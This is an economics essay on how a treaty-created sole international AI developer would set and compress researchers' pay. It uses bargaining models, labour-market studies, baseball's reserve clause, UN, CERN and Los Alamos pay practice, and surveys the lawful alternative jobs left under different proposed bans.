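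Only the highest rival bid affects pay in this model, so the number of rivals matters less than whether a strong one remains. If a second rival values the researcher at $7 million, losing the first reduces pay only from $8.6 million to $7.9 million, while losing both reduces it to $3.7 million. Two competing contractors under MacAskill's plan could therefore be enough to protect most of a star's pay.

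The ban could also lower p and s, an effect the table leaves out. A company in a race falls further behind every week that a key post stays empty, while a sole developer could wait longer for a researcher to accept its terms. It would also employ the former rivals' specialists, some of whom could take over the work. If the researcher's value to the employer fell to $7 million and the share to 0.2, pay would be $2.2 million. A researcher able to rescue a failing training run would still have some leverage.

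As in the earlier case where pay is set individually, the project would have no reason to hire fewer people. The ban just moves $4.9 million a year from the researcher to the project.

### Evidence that outside options move pay

Outside options are hard to study because whatever improves a worker's alternatives often also makes the worker more valuable to the current employer. In *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, Caldwell and Harmon (2019) avoided this problem by studying job openings that workers were likely to hear about from former colleagues. They used monthly Danish records from 2008 to 2016 to measure what happened when those colleagues' new employers began hiring. Ten additional new positions made a worker about 15 percent more likely to change jobs that month and raised the average worker's earnings by about $50 over the year.

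The average gain was small because most workers didn't renegotiate. If the whole gain went to those who did, their base pay rose by about 11 percent. The effect for professionals was twice that for technicians and almost five times that for the least skilled group. People who stayed with their employer gained about a fifth as much as people who moved, so news of other jobs helped even those who stayed.

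*Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, a study of people with two jobs, found a similar divide. When pay in the second job rose, workers in the top quarter of the wage distribution got a raise in their main job and were no more likely to leave it. The lowest-paid workers were more likely to quit but got no significant raise. Frontier AI researchers' pay is well within the top quarter, so their employers probably bargain with them.

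Caldwell and Danieli estimated German workers' outside options from the variety of jobs that similar people hold, and found that 10 percent more options raise pay by about 1.7 percent. Highly educated workers tend to have skills that only a few industries use, but they make up for this by being more willing to commute or move. Their mobility would help little under a ban that applied in every member state.

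Job options in other occupations also give a worker's pay some protection. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2024), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, used 16 million American résumés to see which occupations people move between. They compared a typical local job market with one of the most concentrated, at the 95th percentile. The concentrated market paid about 10 percent less in occupations that people rarely leave for another, such as nursing, and 3 percent less in those they leave easily, such as bank telling. Hospital mergers showed a similar difference between workers with specialised skills and those with general skills.

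These studies support the direction of the effect predicted by the Nash formula better than they support its size. Schubert and colleagues found that a 1 percent rise in pay in the other occupations a worker could enter raises the worker's own pay by only 0.1 percent. With s = 0.3, the formula predicts about 0.7 percent for someone whose alternatives pay nearly as well as the current job. Part of the gap arises because other occupations are only some of a worker's alternatives. But Caldwell and Harmon also found that workers capture much less of an improvement in their options than simple bargaining models imply. Caldwell and Danieli cite research in which changes in the value of being out of work had no effect on wages. The outside option principle would predict this result, since few people would leave a good job for unemployment.

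Workers also need to know their options to use them. Jäger and colleagues asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to switch to their next-best employer, and compared the answers with administrative records. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10 percent expected a change of only 1 percent, because they assumed other employers paid about what they already earned. In a separate online experiment, some participants learned the average wage of similar workers. A rise of 10 percentage points in what people thought they could earn elsewhere made them 2.6 percentage points more likely to say they would quit, but the experiment didn't track whether they did.

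AI researchers probably have some idea of their market value today, since recruiters call them and the press reports their rivals' pay packages. Under the ban they would hear less about it. In the first years, researchers used to earning $8.6 million might overestimate what they could get in applied AI and turn down the project's offers. Later recruits would know only the project's pay and could easily underestimate what they could get in applied AI.

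### Baseball players with and without rival bidders

None of these studies covers star workers who lost every rival bidder in their profession, but American baseball players were once in a similar position. From 1887, a "reserve clause" in their contracts tied each player to one team for as long as the team wanted, and the team could sell the contract to another team. Rosen and Sanderson (2000) explain in *Labor Markets in Professional Sports* that a player's only leverage was to play badly or quit the game. An arbitrator ended the clause's main effects in December 1975, and players with at least six years' experience could then become free agents and negotiate with any team.

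The economist Gerald Scully measured the clause's effect in a 1974 study. Scully estimated how much a player's statistics contributed to winning and how much winning added to a team's revenue, then used both estimates to calculate the player's value to the team and compared it with the player's salary. According to Rosen and Sanderson, salaries under the clause were between 20 and 50 percent of a player's value. Boal and Ransom (2002), in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, put salaries at less than half of that value and possibly as little as one seventh.

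After the clause ended, salaries rose sharply, and by 1989 the gap between pay and value had almost disappeared. *Monopsony Exploitation in Professional Sport* (Humphreys and Pyun, 2015) later found a smaller improvement. It estimated that from 2001 to 2011 teams kept 21 percent of a free agent's value and 89 percent of a rookie's. The figure was 75 percent for players in between, who could take pay disputes to arbitration but not change teams freely. Some of the gap for rookies reflects uncertainty about their talent, but the gap for the middle group suggests that arbitration is a weak substitute for a rival offer.

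In the example at the start, the researcher gets 86 percent of their value with a rival and 37 percent without one. The 37 percent is within Rosen and Sanderson's range for the reserve clause. If a player's next-best job paid a tenth of the player's value to the team, that range implies a share s between about 0.11 and 0.44, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for stars facing a single bidder.

Pay fell much less when the reserve clause first came in. Ashcraft and Depken (2014), in *The Introduction of the Reserve Clause in Major League Baseball*, used the salaries of 29 good players from the 1880s, which a magazine had printed in 1914. After 1887, their pay fell by 8 to 10 percent, allowing for performance and the economy. The extra pay for changing teams fell by half, and better players were no more able than others to avoid the loss. The sample is very small and covers only three seasons under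 the binding clause. Teams had also been reserving some players informally since 1879, so players had already lost some bargaining power before the measured fall.

Mergers between rival leagues are a closer match for a treaty that combines competing laboratories into one project. Teams could enforce the reserve clause only within their own league, so a new league brought new bidders for players. Baseball salaries rose quickly when rival leagues appeared in 1882, 1901 and 1913. According to Boal and Ransom, salaries usually fell by about half when the dominant league bought out or absorbed a rival, which is similar to the 57 percent fall predicted in the example. In American football, salaries stopped rising and may have fallen when two leagues merged in the 1960s.

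Team owners later tried to get the same result by agreement. *The Empire Strikes Out* (Beitler, 2007) describes how they stopped bidding for one another's free agents after a meeting in October 1985. No other team was interested in Detroit's Kirk Gibson, the top position player available that winter. Of 33 free agents, 29 stayed with their old teams, compared with 20 of 46 the year before. Baseball's revenue grew from about $700 million in 1985 to $1 billion in 1988, so the players hadn't become less valuable. The owners eventually paid $280 million in compensation.

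According to Boal and Ransom's survey, coal companies in early twentieth-century company towns held pay less than 5 percent below its competitive level, because miners could easily move to another mine. Baseball players couldn't move to another team, and the gap between their pay and the competitive level was the largest that Boal and Ransom found in any American job market. Frontier researchers would be more like the players under a worldwide ban, but if important states stayed out of the treaty, researchers willing to move there would be more like the miners.

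The comparison with baseball has limits. Most players who quit would have earned an ordinary wage, while some top researchers could still earn millions in applied AI and so would lose a smaller share of their pay. Before baseball had a draft, teams also competed to sign new players, who could receive part of their future value as a signing bonus. The project's recruits could not bargain this way, because no rival could lawfully compete to give them even their first frontier job.

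Baseball teams also kept playing each other, so a star was worth about as much to a team under the reserve clause as without it, but a researcher's value could fall once the race ended. A researcher's contribution is harder to measure than a player's, which baseball statistics show fairly clearly, because hundreds of people work on a frontier model. Today a competing offer is some evidence of a researcher's worth, and the project's researchers would have no such offers to cite when negotiating pay.

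## How an international project would set pay, and what else it could offer

Companies that compete for researchers learn what to pay when rivals outbid them. A sole legal developer would seldom lose anyone to a rival, so its member governments would need another way to set salaries. Most international organisations use administered pay, which means they set salaries using rules, grades and comparisons.

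### Copying pay from elsewhere

The United Nations uses two rules to set pay. For professional staff, who are recruited worldwide, it follows the Noblemaire principle, which matches pay to the best-paid national civil service. The reasoning is that an organisation that needs staff from every member state must also attract people from the state with the highest salaries. In 2025 the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which oversees UN pay, found that the US federal civil service was still the best paid. Of the four other services compared, Austria's came closest, with cash pay 25.6 percent below the US level after adjustment for living costs. In the Netherlands it was 36.4 percent below.

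The UN pays somewhat more than the US federal government. UNDP, the UN's development agency, gives three traditional reasons: most staff live abroad, they join later and so have shorter careers, and they have fewer chances of promotion. According to the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC, 2026), this margin is allowed to range from 10 to 20 percent and now stands at 17 percent, the level at which the Commission starts limiting pay increases. In February 2026 New York's living costs justified a pay index of 179.3, but the UN allowed only 175.6. *Impact of the review of the Post Adjustment of New York* (Pagan, 2026) explains that the UN then scaled back the indices of all other duty stations in proportion. In July the Commission proposed keeping New York pay at its current level until the end of 2028.

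For locally recruited staff, such as clerks and guards, the UN follows the Flemming principle. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal describes this as offering conditions comparable to the best among other employers in the area. A later wording, in FICSA's *Professional Salaries and Allowances*, limits this to conditions among the best "without being the absolute best".

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a closer model for an AI project because it recruits mainly from private high-technology companies. It reviews pay every five years. According to its *2021 5YR Staff salary review FAQ*, consultants compared pay in most grades with the 75th percentile of high-technology pay in Switzerland and Germany, and pay in the three lowest grades with the local median.

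The results don't bind CERN's member states, which may also consider the budget. The CERN Staff Association's *CERN’s Five-Yearly Review* puts the gap between CERN's salaries and those of its main recruitment markets at about 41 percent in 2010, 31 percent in 2015 and 9 percent in 2021. CERN never made a general catch-up payment, and the association thinks that changes in method explain much of the narrowing. At the UN, the ICSC found in 2025 that the OECD paid 26 percent more than the UN and the World Bank 30 percent more, but the ICSC's rules don't let such findings affect UN salaries. Some commissioners worried that publicising the gap would hurt morale.

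All these rules also depend on pay in another labour market. A CERN-style survey of AI companies today would pick up the high salaries that their competition produces, but once the ban had closed their frontier teams, there would be no frontier salaries to survey. The project could take the salaries from the last survey before the ban and raise them each year, match pay at applied AI companies, or follow the UN scale. Suppose a researcher earned $2 million before the ban and could now earn $1 million in applied AI. If the old salary rose by 1.35 percent a year, the increase that the CERN Council approved for basic salaries in 2026, it would reach about $2.3 million after ten years. Matching applied AI pay would give $1 million, and the UN scale would give less than $300,000. Governments could defend any of these figures as fair, so the choice of comparison would largely determine researchers'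 pay.

### What international organisations pay now

UN professionals receive a base salary plus a "post adjustment" for living costs. ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* gives a base of $126,441 after tax for the top step of grade P-5, the highest of the five professional grades. New York's adjustment in February 2026 was 75.6 percent, for a total of about $222,000. In San Francisco the total would be about $227,000, only 2 percent more, because the UN adjusts for local prices, not local companies' pay. CERN's *Pay, Benefits, and Support* lists minimum starting salaries, also after tax.

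| Position | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| CERN research fellow, 3–6 years after a PhD | CHF 88,000 after tax |
| CERN staff, minimum for grade 7 | CHF 130,000 after tax |
| UN P-4, middle of the grade, New York | $167,000 after tax |
| UN P-5, top step, New York | $222,000 after tax |
| UN director (D-2), top step, New York | $270,000 after tax |
| UN under-secretary-general, New York | $304,000 after tax |
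| OpenAI researcher, base salary only | $245,000–685,000 before tax |
| OpenAI employee, average stock | $1.5 million before tax |

Even an OpenAI researcher with the lowest base salary in the table and average stock would receive about $1.75 million. If half went in tax, they would keep about $870,000, more than three times what a top UN director takes home. The comparison is rough because the stock average isn't specific to researchers. International organisations also offer pensions, family allowances and help with school fees. CERN, for example, pays CHF 482 a month for each dependent child. These benefits are valuable to someone earning $150,000 but would hardly affect a choice between jobs paying $270,000 and $1.75 million.

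### Matching what people earned before

Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had to hire scientists quickly from both universities and companies. It set their salaries by two standards. One was a government scale based on a scientist's degrees and the number of years since receiving them. The other, called "no loss no gain", matched their previous pay. Universities normally paid for ten months a year, so the laboratory raised academic salaries by a fifth to cover twelve.

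Neither standard reflected how useful someone was to the laboratory. Scientists from industry earned more than those from universities because they always had. Technicians without degrees received the market rate, so they often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them.

The laboratory had also promised raises without any procedure for granting them. In June 1943 its new personnel director, the physicist D. L. Hughes, drew up a pay scale that virtually froze salaries above $400 a month (roughly $90,000 a year in today's money). The authorities didn't approve it until February 1944, and nobody could be promoted before then. An army contracting officer in Los Angeles, who knew little about the laboratory's work, could veto its salary decisions. Hughes's successor, C. D. Shane, accepted the job in 1944 only on the understanding that this veto would mostly end. The two sides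 didn't settle salary policy completely until the war was over.

Los Alamos still doubled its working population about every nine months. Many senior scientists were eager to join. The laboratory had much more trouble finding junior ones, so the army assigned it conscripts with technical training. An AI project in peacetime could expect some of the same enthusiasm but would have no conscripts.

Matching previous pay would be much harder in AI, because the differences in pay are larger. A former OpenAI researcher could earn $2 million while a former university researcher earned $200,000 for the same job. Matching would also work for only one generation, since a new graduate hired ten years after the ban would have no frontier salary to match. The project could then protect the pay of its first recruits and put everyone else on a lower scale. The UN did something similar when it introduced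 its current scale, and it still lists special pay points for staff whose pay was above the new maximum.

### Who would be overpaid and who would leave

Pay compression means salaries vary less than the value of people's work does, or less than what other employers would pay them. A UN under-secretary-general's base salary is about four times that of the most junior professional. At Chinese AI companies, the few highest-paid people reportedly each earn more than thirty times as much as a researcher in the largest group.

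CERN's 2021 review found that its pay scale was compressed at both ends. For jobs in the three lowest grades, Swiss employers paid 92 percent of CERN's salaries and employers in neighbouring France paid 57 percent. But Swiss high-technology companies paid up to 29 percent more than CERN for jobs at director level, and they consistently paid more for computing staff, whom an AI project would need in large numbers.

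In most organisations with compressed pay, the best people leave for employers that pay them more. The ban would change who can leave this way. The invented figures below, in thousands of dollars a year, assume that people care only about pay.

| Job | Value to the project | Best other legal job | Project pay | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office administrator | 100 | 90 | 140 | Stays; many others apply |
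| Security engineer | 900 | 600 | 350 | Leaves or never applies |
| Pre-training specialist | 5,000 | 300 | 500 | Stays |
| Research leader who could run an applied AI company | 10,000 | 3,000 | 800 | Leaves or never applies |

The pre-training specialist is paid a tenth of what the work is worth but stays, because nobody else can legally use the same skills. The security engineer is paid much closer to the value of the work but leaves. Losing security engineers would be a serious problem for a project that depends on security as much as MAGIC does.

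Raising the whole scale would be expensive. If the project kept the same ratios between grades, paying the security engineer $600,000 would require giving everyone a 71 percent raise, including the administrator who is already overpaid.

Governments that hire AI specialists usually add an allowance instead. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advertised research jobs in 2025 at up to £145,000. At the top level, the base salary was £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" added £76,230. The total is less than a fifth of the average salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary, even excluding shares. The institute has still hired prominent people, including Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This shows that some excellent researchers will accept much lower pay for work they believe in, but the institute is far smaller than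 an international project, which might need thousands of them.

An allowance is easy to justify while companies offer the same people several times the project's pay. After the ban, a finance ministry could still see that security engineers earn more elsewhere, but it would have no such evidence for pre-training specialists and might conclude that they no longer needed an allowance.

### Staff or contractors

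The project could avoid a public pay scale by leaving employment to companies, as MacAskill suggests in his plan for an Intelsat for AGI. The original Intelsat worked this way. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), an American company, COMSAT, managed the satellite system and awarded other companies competitive contracts for the development work. Companies from member countries received contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

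With a single AI contractor, companies would compete for the contract but not for researchers afterwards. The winner might still pay more than the UN, since a private company can set salaries individually, but it would have little reason to match what its former rivals had paid. Rebidding the contract every few years would help only slightly, because a company that had lost couldn't offer anyone frontier work in the meantime.

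Two or three contractors could restore much of the bidding, as the earlier examples showed, but only if their contracts gave them similar work and left them free to hire from each other. If one company did all the pre-training and another did all the safety testing, each would be the only buyer of its own specialists' skills. A funder might want to forbid hiring between contractors, because moves between teams delay projects and raise costs.

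The companies would also need a reason to bid for researchers. Under a cost-plus contract, the funder reimburses a company's costs and adds a fee. The company then loses nothing by paying researchers more, so the funder will usually want a limit. In 2024, the US government's limit for its own contracts was $646,000 in pay for any one employee. Companies may add their own money, but if AI contractors had no other income from frontier work, a similar limit could become the most that any of them offered. They would then compete for researchers through job titles, computing time and freedom to choose projects.

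A fixed-price contract would give companies a stronger incentive to compete for researchers. A contractor that finished a training run cheaply would keep the savings, so it would pay a lot for someone who could prevent a failed run. But the contractor would also gain from cutting corners on safety, and preventing that is one of the main purposes of a single project. Governments might therefore accept weaker competition for researchers in return for closer control of the work.

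### Replacing company shares

An organisation like CERN has no shares to give its staff, while most of the pay at OpenAI comes in shares. Some researchers choose an employer largely for the shares it offers. Axios reports that some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a possible stock market listing.

The project could pay cash instead. Replacing $1.5 million of stock a year for 5,000 people would cost $7.5 billion. It might cost less, because many people would accept a smaller guaranteed sum over shares that could lose value. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so even the full $7.5 billion would be less than 1 percent of the cost of that run. The difficulty would be political, since governments would have to explain why an international official earned several times as much as a president or prime minister.

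The project in MacAskill's plan would have shares. Member governments would hold most of them, but companies and individuals could buy some without voting rights. The project could also reserve some of these non-voting shares for its researchers. If the project had a legal monopoly on AGI, its shares might be worth more than any company's today. But researchers with a large stake in the project's profits would have an incentive to play down evidence that a system was too dangerous to release. Governments might prefer to pay a fixed salary for that reason alone.

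If the project used contractors, researchers could keep their company shares, but the choice of contractor would affect their value. Under MacAskill's plan the project, not the contractor, owns the resulting models, so even the winning company's shares might rise less than its employees hoped. The savings of researchers at the losing companies could shrink just as they had to apply to the winner for a job. Some researchers who had already sold shares would be rich enough to work for the project at almost any salary, or to retire.

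### Whether exclusive access would attract researchers

Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's exclusive resources and reputation to attract top researchers. They mention CERN as another organisation that controls a unique facility. In 2020, more than 20,000 people applied for 135 staff jobs there, about 150 for each job. Candidates turned down only about 5 percent of CERN's offers from 2016 to 2019. The number of applications was still high in 2026, according to the *Report by the Chair of TREF* (Verth, 2026). TREF is a forum where CERN discusses employment conditions with its member states and staff.

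These figures support the claim less than they seem to. CERN's staff are mostly engineers, technicians and administrators, and most of the physicists who use its accelerators work for universities elsewhere. A physicist can therefore use CERN's unique machine without accepting CERN's pay. MAGIC would hire its scientists directly, so they would have to accept its pay and restrictions.

A compensating differential is the pay people give up for a job's attractions or demand for its drawbacks. The best-known estimate for researchers comes from Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Stern asked biologists with PhDs about the job offers they had received, including ones they had turned down. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom, which would make comparisons between people misleading. Jobs that allowed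 scientists to publish their research paid about 25 percent less than those that didn't.

Stern's sample was small and limited to one field. Sauermann and Roach later surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). Most wanted the freedom to publish, but they differed widely in how much pay they would give up for it. A project could therefore recruit some people for less pay by offering scientific freedom, but it couldn't estimate how many from an average such as Stern's 25 percent.

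Stern's result suggests that MAGIC would need to pay more, because the people in his study gave up money for openness, while MAGIC's staff would work in secret, in separate compartments. If a researcher would take an open job for $750,000, the same job without publication might have to pay $1 million. The gap may be smaller when compared with today's companies, since they already keep much of their frontier research secret. Los Alamos partly made up for its secrecy by letting its scientists talk to each other. Its weekly colloquium gave all the scientific staff a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's progress. The organisers accepted the security risk because they thought the colloquium kept up a sense of common effort. MAGIC's compartments would rule out such meetings.

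Researchers have recently turned down very large job offers, though often only briefly. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, refused about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later.

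Axios also reports that several of Meta's most prized recruits soon left despite their high pay, some for OpenAI. It reports, from an unnamed source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about people joining for the money and not the mission. But none of these people had to choose between high pay and frontier work. Deitke and Tulloch both had start-ups to stay with, and those who left Meta for OpenAI could expect good pay there too. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence of how many researchers would accept a UN salary to keep working on frontier models.

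Access to computing power is probably MAGIC's strongest attraction. Suppose a researcher values working with frontier-scale computing power at $500,000 a year. Today she earns $2 million at one company, and a rival offers the same pay and similar computing power. Neither company can pay her less in exchange for that access, because she could move to the other and get both.

After the ban, her best alternative is an applied AI job that pays $1 million and has no frontier computing. The project can now hire her for slightly more than $500,000. Hausenloy and colleagues are right in the sense that exclusive access halves the salary the project needs to offer. But she is much worse off, because pay and computing together were worth $2.5 million a year to her before the ban and are worth only slightly more than $1 million after it. The project's computing lowers her pay only because the ban has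 taken frontier computing away from everyone else.

The project could also offer something no company had, such as the larger training runs in MacAskill's plan. If working on these raised the value of access from $500,000 to $700,000, the extra $200,000 would be a real benefit. Whether the researcher gained from it would depend on her bargaining position, since the project could respond by lowering her pay to $300,000.

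She might also get less computing time than she expected. Today, a researcher whose laboratory rejects an idea can take it to a competitor or start a company. If a committee at the only legal developer refused to give her experiment computing time, she would have no legal way to run it at frontier scale. Researchers who cared most about their own ideas might therefore want more pay to join the project, even though it had the world's largest computers.

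## Legal ways out: universities, applied AI and other fields

A researcher who disliked the project's pay or committees could leave for any other lawful job. How much AI work that would include depends on what the treaty bans. Some proposals forbid only very large training runs, while others also forbid research that makes AI more capable, even if it needs few chips.

### What each ban leaves legal

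MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has no article on research. A former OpenAI employee could therefore invent a better training algorithm, test it on a model just below the 10^27 FLOP limit and publish the result. Such algorithms get more out of each FLOP, so the project could lower the limit later.

Hausenloy and colleagues would make MAGIC the only institution allowed to do advanced AI research "beyond a defined capability level". They also expect to lower their compute threshold as algorithms improve, so the range of lawful jobs outside would shrink over time. Former MAGIC staff would have even less choice, because non-compete clauses would bar them from "similar AI projects", though the paper doesn't define "similar".

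The most detailed rules are in Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote it for a full halt, but a treaty that allowed a single project could apply the same rules to everyone outside that project.

| Work outside the project | MacAskill's plan | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Legal up to 10^27 FLOP | Legal up to 10^22 FLOP; needs approval up to 10^24 |
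| Further training of an existing model | Legal up to 10^27 FLOP | Legal up to 10^22 FLOP; needs approval up to 10^23 |
| Better training methods for general-purpose AI | Legal | Restricted if the gain is large |
| Methods for training across many scattered sites | Legal | Restricted |
| AI that doesn't rely on machine learning | Legal | Restricted |
| Better AI chips, or better ways to make them | Legal | Restricted |
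| AI for a specific use, such as diagnosis or drug discovery | Legal | Legal, within the training limits |

MIRI's draft divides restricted research into "controlled" and "banned" topics. Researchers may continue work on controlled topics, but their government has to monitor it and open it to international review. Member states must prevent work on banned topics, and must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. An international research division, rather than the draft itself, would decide which topics belong in each group, and it could change those decisions later. In an emergency, the agency's director could also change what counts as restricted immediately, for up to thirty days. A researcher who left for a job in efficient training methods might find the work illegal a month later, and would presumably want extra pay for that risk.

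Small differences in wording could affect thousands of jobs. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, another version of the same text, has no exemption for specific applications. It also restricts improving the methods for creating frontier models in any way that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. An engineer who compresses a chatbot to make it cheaper to run might be doing restricted research under this version, but probably not under MIRI's main draft.

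### Universities

Researchers who want to publish would probably look at universities first. In 2025 the median nine-month salary in American computing departments was $128,000 for a newly hired assistant professor and $214,000 for a newly hired full professor, according to *Faculty Salaries*, a survey by the Computing Research Association. Professors can often add summer pay from research grants, and three extra months would raise the full professor's pay to about $285,000.

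The number of posts may be a bigger obstacle than the pay. The departments in the survey hired only 316 tenure-track professors in 2025, 259 of them at the lowest rank. MIRI estimates that there are 5,000 frontier researchers. If a tenth of them wanted such a job, 500 people would be competing with that year's new PhDs for these posts. Universities in other countries hire too, and governments could pay for extra places, but most applicants would not get a post in the first year.

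Academic careers have also become less attractive. Average American faculty pay rose by 2.3 percent between 2024–25 and 2025–26, less than inflation, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP, 2026) put at 2.7 percent. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that a third of young scientists who had planned academic research careers changed their minds in spring 2025, as the government tightened policy on science funding and foreign students.

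Most university laboratories could keep their equipment under MIRI's rules. Clusters of more than sixteen H100 chips would have to move into monitored facilities, and MIRI's *Summary* puts a well-funded university laboratory at about that size. But if the research division banned work on better training methods, a professor hired for that expertise couldn't pass on new ideas to students.

### Applied AI and new companies

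Applied AI would probably employ more former frontier researchers than universities would. Under MacAskill's plan, a company that adapts existing models for hospitals or law firms could carry on much as before. Under MIRI's draft, it could train for about a week on sixteen H100s without permission. For a longer run, it would have to disclose all its code and training data, use only approved techniques and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of an existing model would become illegal at 10^23 FLOP, or about ten weeks on the same chips.

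The pay for these jobs is hard to predict. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports a National Association of Colleges and Employers survey of 150 organisations, which expected to pay new engineering PhDs an average of $117,375 in 2026 and new computer science PhDs slightly more. An experienced frontier researcher could ask for far more. But the $1 million that earlier examples used for applied AI is an assumption about what a strong researcher would earn, and many people would get less, especially if thousands started looking for work in the same month.

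Demand could also rise. If nobody outside the project could lawfully train a better model, the existing ones would stay useful for longer, and companies would compete by building better products on them. That would help people who specialise in the later stages of training, but much less if the project sold access to its own, stronger models.

A researcher could also start a company. Under MacAskill's rules, a founder could spend about $500 million on chips at mid-2025 prices and still need two years of training to reach the limit. Under MIRI's draft, a founder could offer investors specialised systems or products built on old models, but not a chance of owning the next frontier model, so I expect they would invest much less.

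### Chip design, finance and other sciences

Chip design would suit the minority of frontier researchers who write low-level code for AI hardware. The larger training runs in MacAskill's proposal would increase demand for their skills. MIRI's draft would still allow them to work on phone chips, for example, but would restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips.

Trading firms want people who know statistics, write fast code and have run large computing clusters. Most of these firms are private, so reliable pay figures are scarce. They guard their methods closely, and under MIRI's reporting rule they would have to show inspectors the code and data behind any model above 10^22 FLOP. So they might keep their models small and have less need for specialists in large ones.

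Scher and colleagues want to encourage AI research in medicine, materials and climate science. In the United States, former frontier researchers would enter these fields at a bad time. According to Scientific American, the National Science Foundation terminated about $1 billion in grants in 2025, and by early 2026 more than 10,000 people with STEM doctorates had lost or left their jobs because of cuts to the federal workforce.

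### Alignment research outside the project

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some of them need the most capable models. A researcher who wants to know whether a new system hides dangerous abilities, or behaves differently when it recognises a test, can't find out by studying an older system that can do neither. They would have to join the project or get access from it.

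Much other alignment work could continue outside the project. Theorists need few chips, and people who study models' inner workings can use existing models with downloadable weights. Hausenloy and colleagues expect outsiders to work on interpretability, on formal proofs that a system will stay within limits, and ultimately on giving AI the right values. But a frontier model from the start of the ban could be badly out of date five years later, and findings about it might not apply to the project's newest systems.

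MIRI's research rules could also stop some alignment work that needs little computing. A researcher who thought machine learning was inherently unsafe and wanted to develop an alternative would be doing restricted research. Someone whose safer training method also made models much more capable might be, too. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for alignment, and it made chatbots far more useful. MIRI's draft allows exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no general exemption for alignment research.

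### Retirement and the effect of wealth

Some senior researchers wouldn't need another job. An OpenAI employee who received the average $1.5 million of stock a year for five years, and kept half after tax, would have $3.75 million even if the shares never rose. Early employees may have many times that.

Wealth usually raises the pay a person needs to keep working. Suppose people can spend 3 percent of their savings each year, and will keep a demanding job only if it lets them spend 50 percent more than that. Someone with $4 million can spend $120,000 a year without working, so the job has to pay $60,000 after tax. It has to pay $300,000 to someone with $20 million, and $1.5 million to someone with $100 million. A UN director's salary of $270,000 after tax would be enough only for the first of these people.

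The effect reverses for people who would rather work on frontier AI than retire. If the researcher with $20 million would give up 10 percent of their yearly spending to keep the job, the project could charge them $60,000 a year to work there. In both cases, wealth makes pay a weaker incentive. The project would have to persuade its richest researchers to stay with interesting work and good working conditions, since few governments could afford to pay them enough.

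This problem would fade. People hired after the ban would never have owned shares in a frontier company, so most would need their salaries. The project would be most likely to lose rich senior staff in its first years, when it would also depend most on their experience.

### Who would leave first

If the project pays everyone the same, the researchers with the best outside offers have the most reason to leave. Suppose it pays $800,000 and employs 1,000 researchers whose best outside offers are spread evenly between $300,000 and $1.3 million. If they care only about money, the 500 with offers above $800,000 will leave.

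A badly designed pay review could make this worse. The remaining 500 have outside offers averaging $550,000. If the project cut pay to that average, another 250 would leave. A second review on the same principle would cut pay to $425,000, and only 125 people would stay. Economists call this adverse selection.

Retention depends heavily on whether researchers value the work itself. A researcher stays if pay plus the value they place on frontier work at least equals their outside offer. If half of the 1,000 would give up $600,000 a year to do frontier work, all 500 of them stay at the original pay of $800,000. Half of the other 500 leave, so the project keeps 750 people, including 250 of the 500 with the best offers.

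The evidence from the biologists who accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish suggests that some researchers will give up pay for work they prefer, but that the strength of this preference varies widely. The preference could create a different problem for a project whose purpose is safety, because the people most willing to stay for low pay would include those most eager to build frontier systems, and they might be reluctant to stop building when a system looked dangerous.

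A good outside offer is also an imperfect sign of someone's value to the project. As the earlier comparison of jobs showed, a pre-training specialist can be worth far more to the project than a security engineer and still have a worse outside offer. The selection argument is therefore strongest for people whose skills are useful everywhere.

### Physicists after the supercollider

In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, after about $2 billion of spending. The American Institute of Physics estimated that this affected about 15,000 jobs nationwide. Particle physics remained legal, but many physicists had moved to Texas for a machine that was never finished.

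Their prospects depended on what other work they had. At Harvard, most professors could return to other projects, but two engineers lost their jobs, The Harvard Crimson reported. In Texas, some physicists had found work by 1995 and others hadn't, according to AIP's *Physics Today*. One accelerator physicist had spent the previous year mostly collecting and shutting down the laboratory's computers.

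Many of the newly unemployed physicists went to Wall Street, according to a letter from two researchers quoted in KUNC's *Note To Wall Street* (2011). The Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle* says that the cancellation drove many promising young people out of physics. Neither source gives a number, and it is unclear how many came back. The Harvard case suggests that those who left physics were the people without secure posts, rather than the best people taking better offers.

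Physicists who wanted to return could go to CERN instead, because it built the Large Hadron Collider, but AI researchers could return only to the project they had left.

### Stem-cell researchers after 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. American scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

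Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited 16 core articles in the field. They compared American papers with foreign ones, and used research on RNA interference, another breakthrough from 1998, to estimate what would have happened without the policy. American output was about 59 percent below the expected level in 2002–2003, but only 29 percent below in 2004–2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

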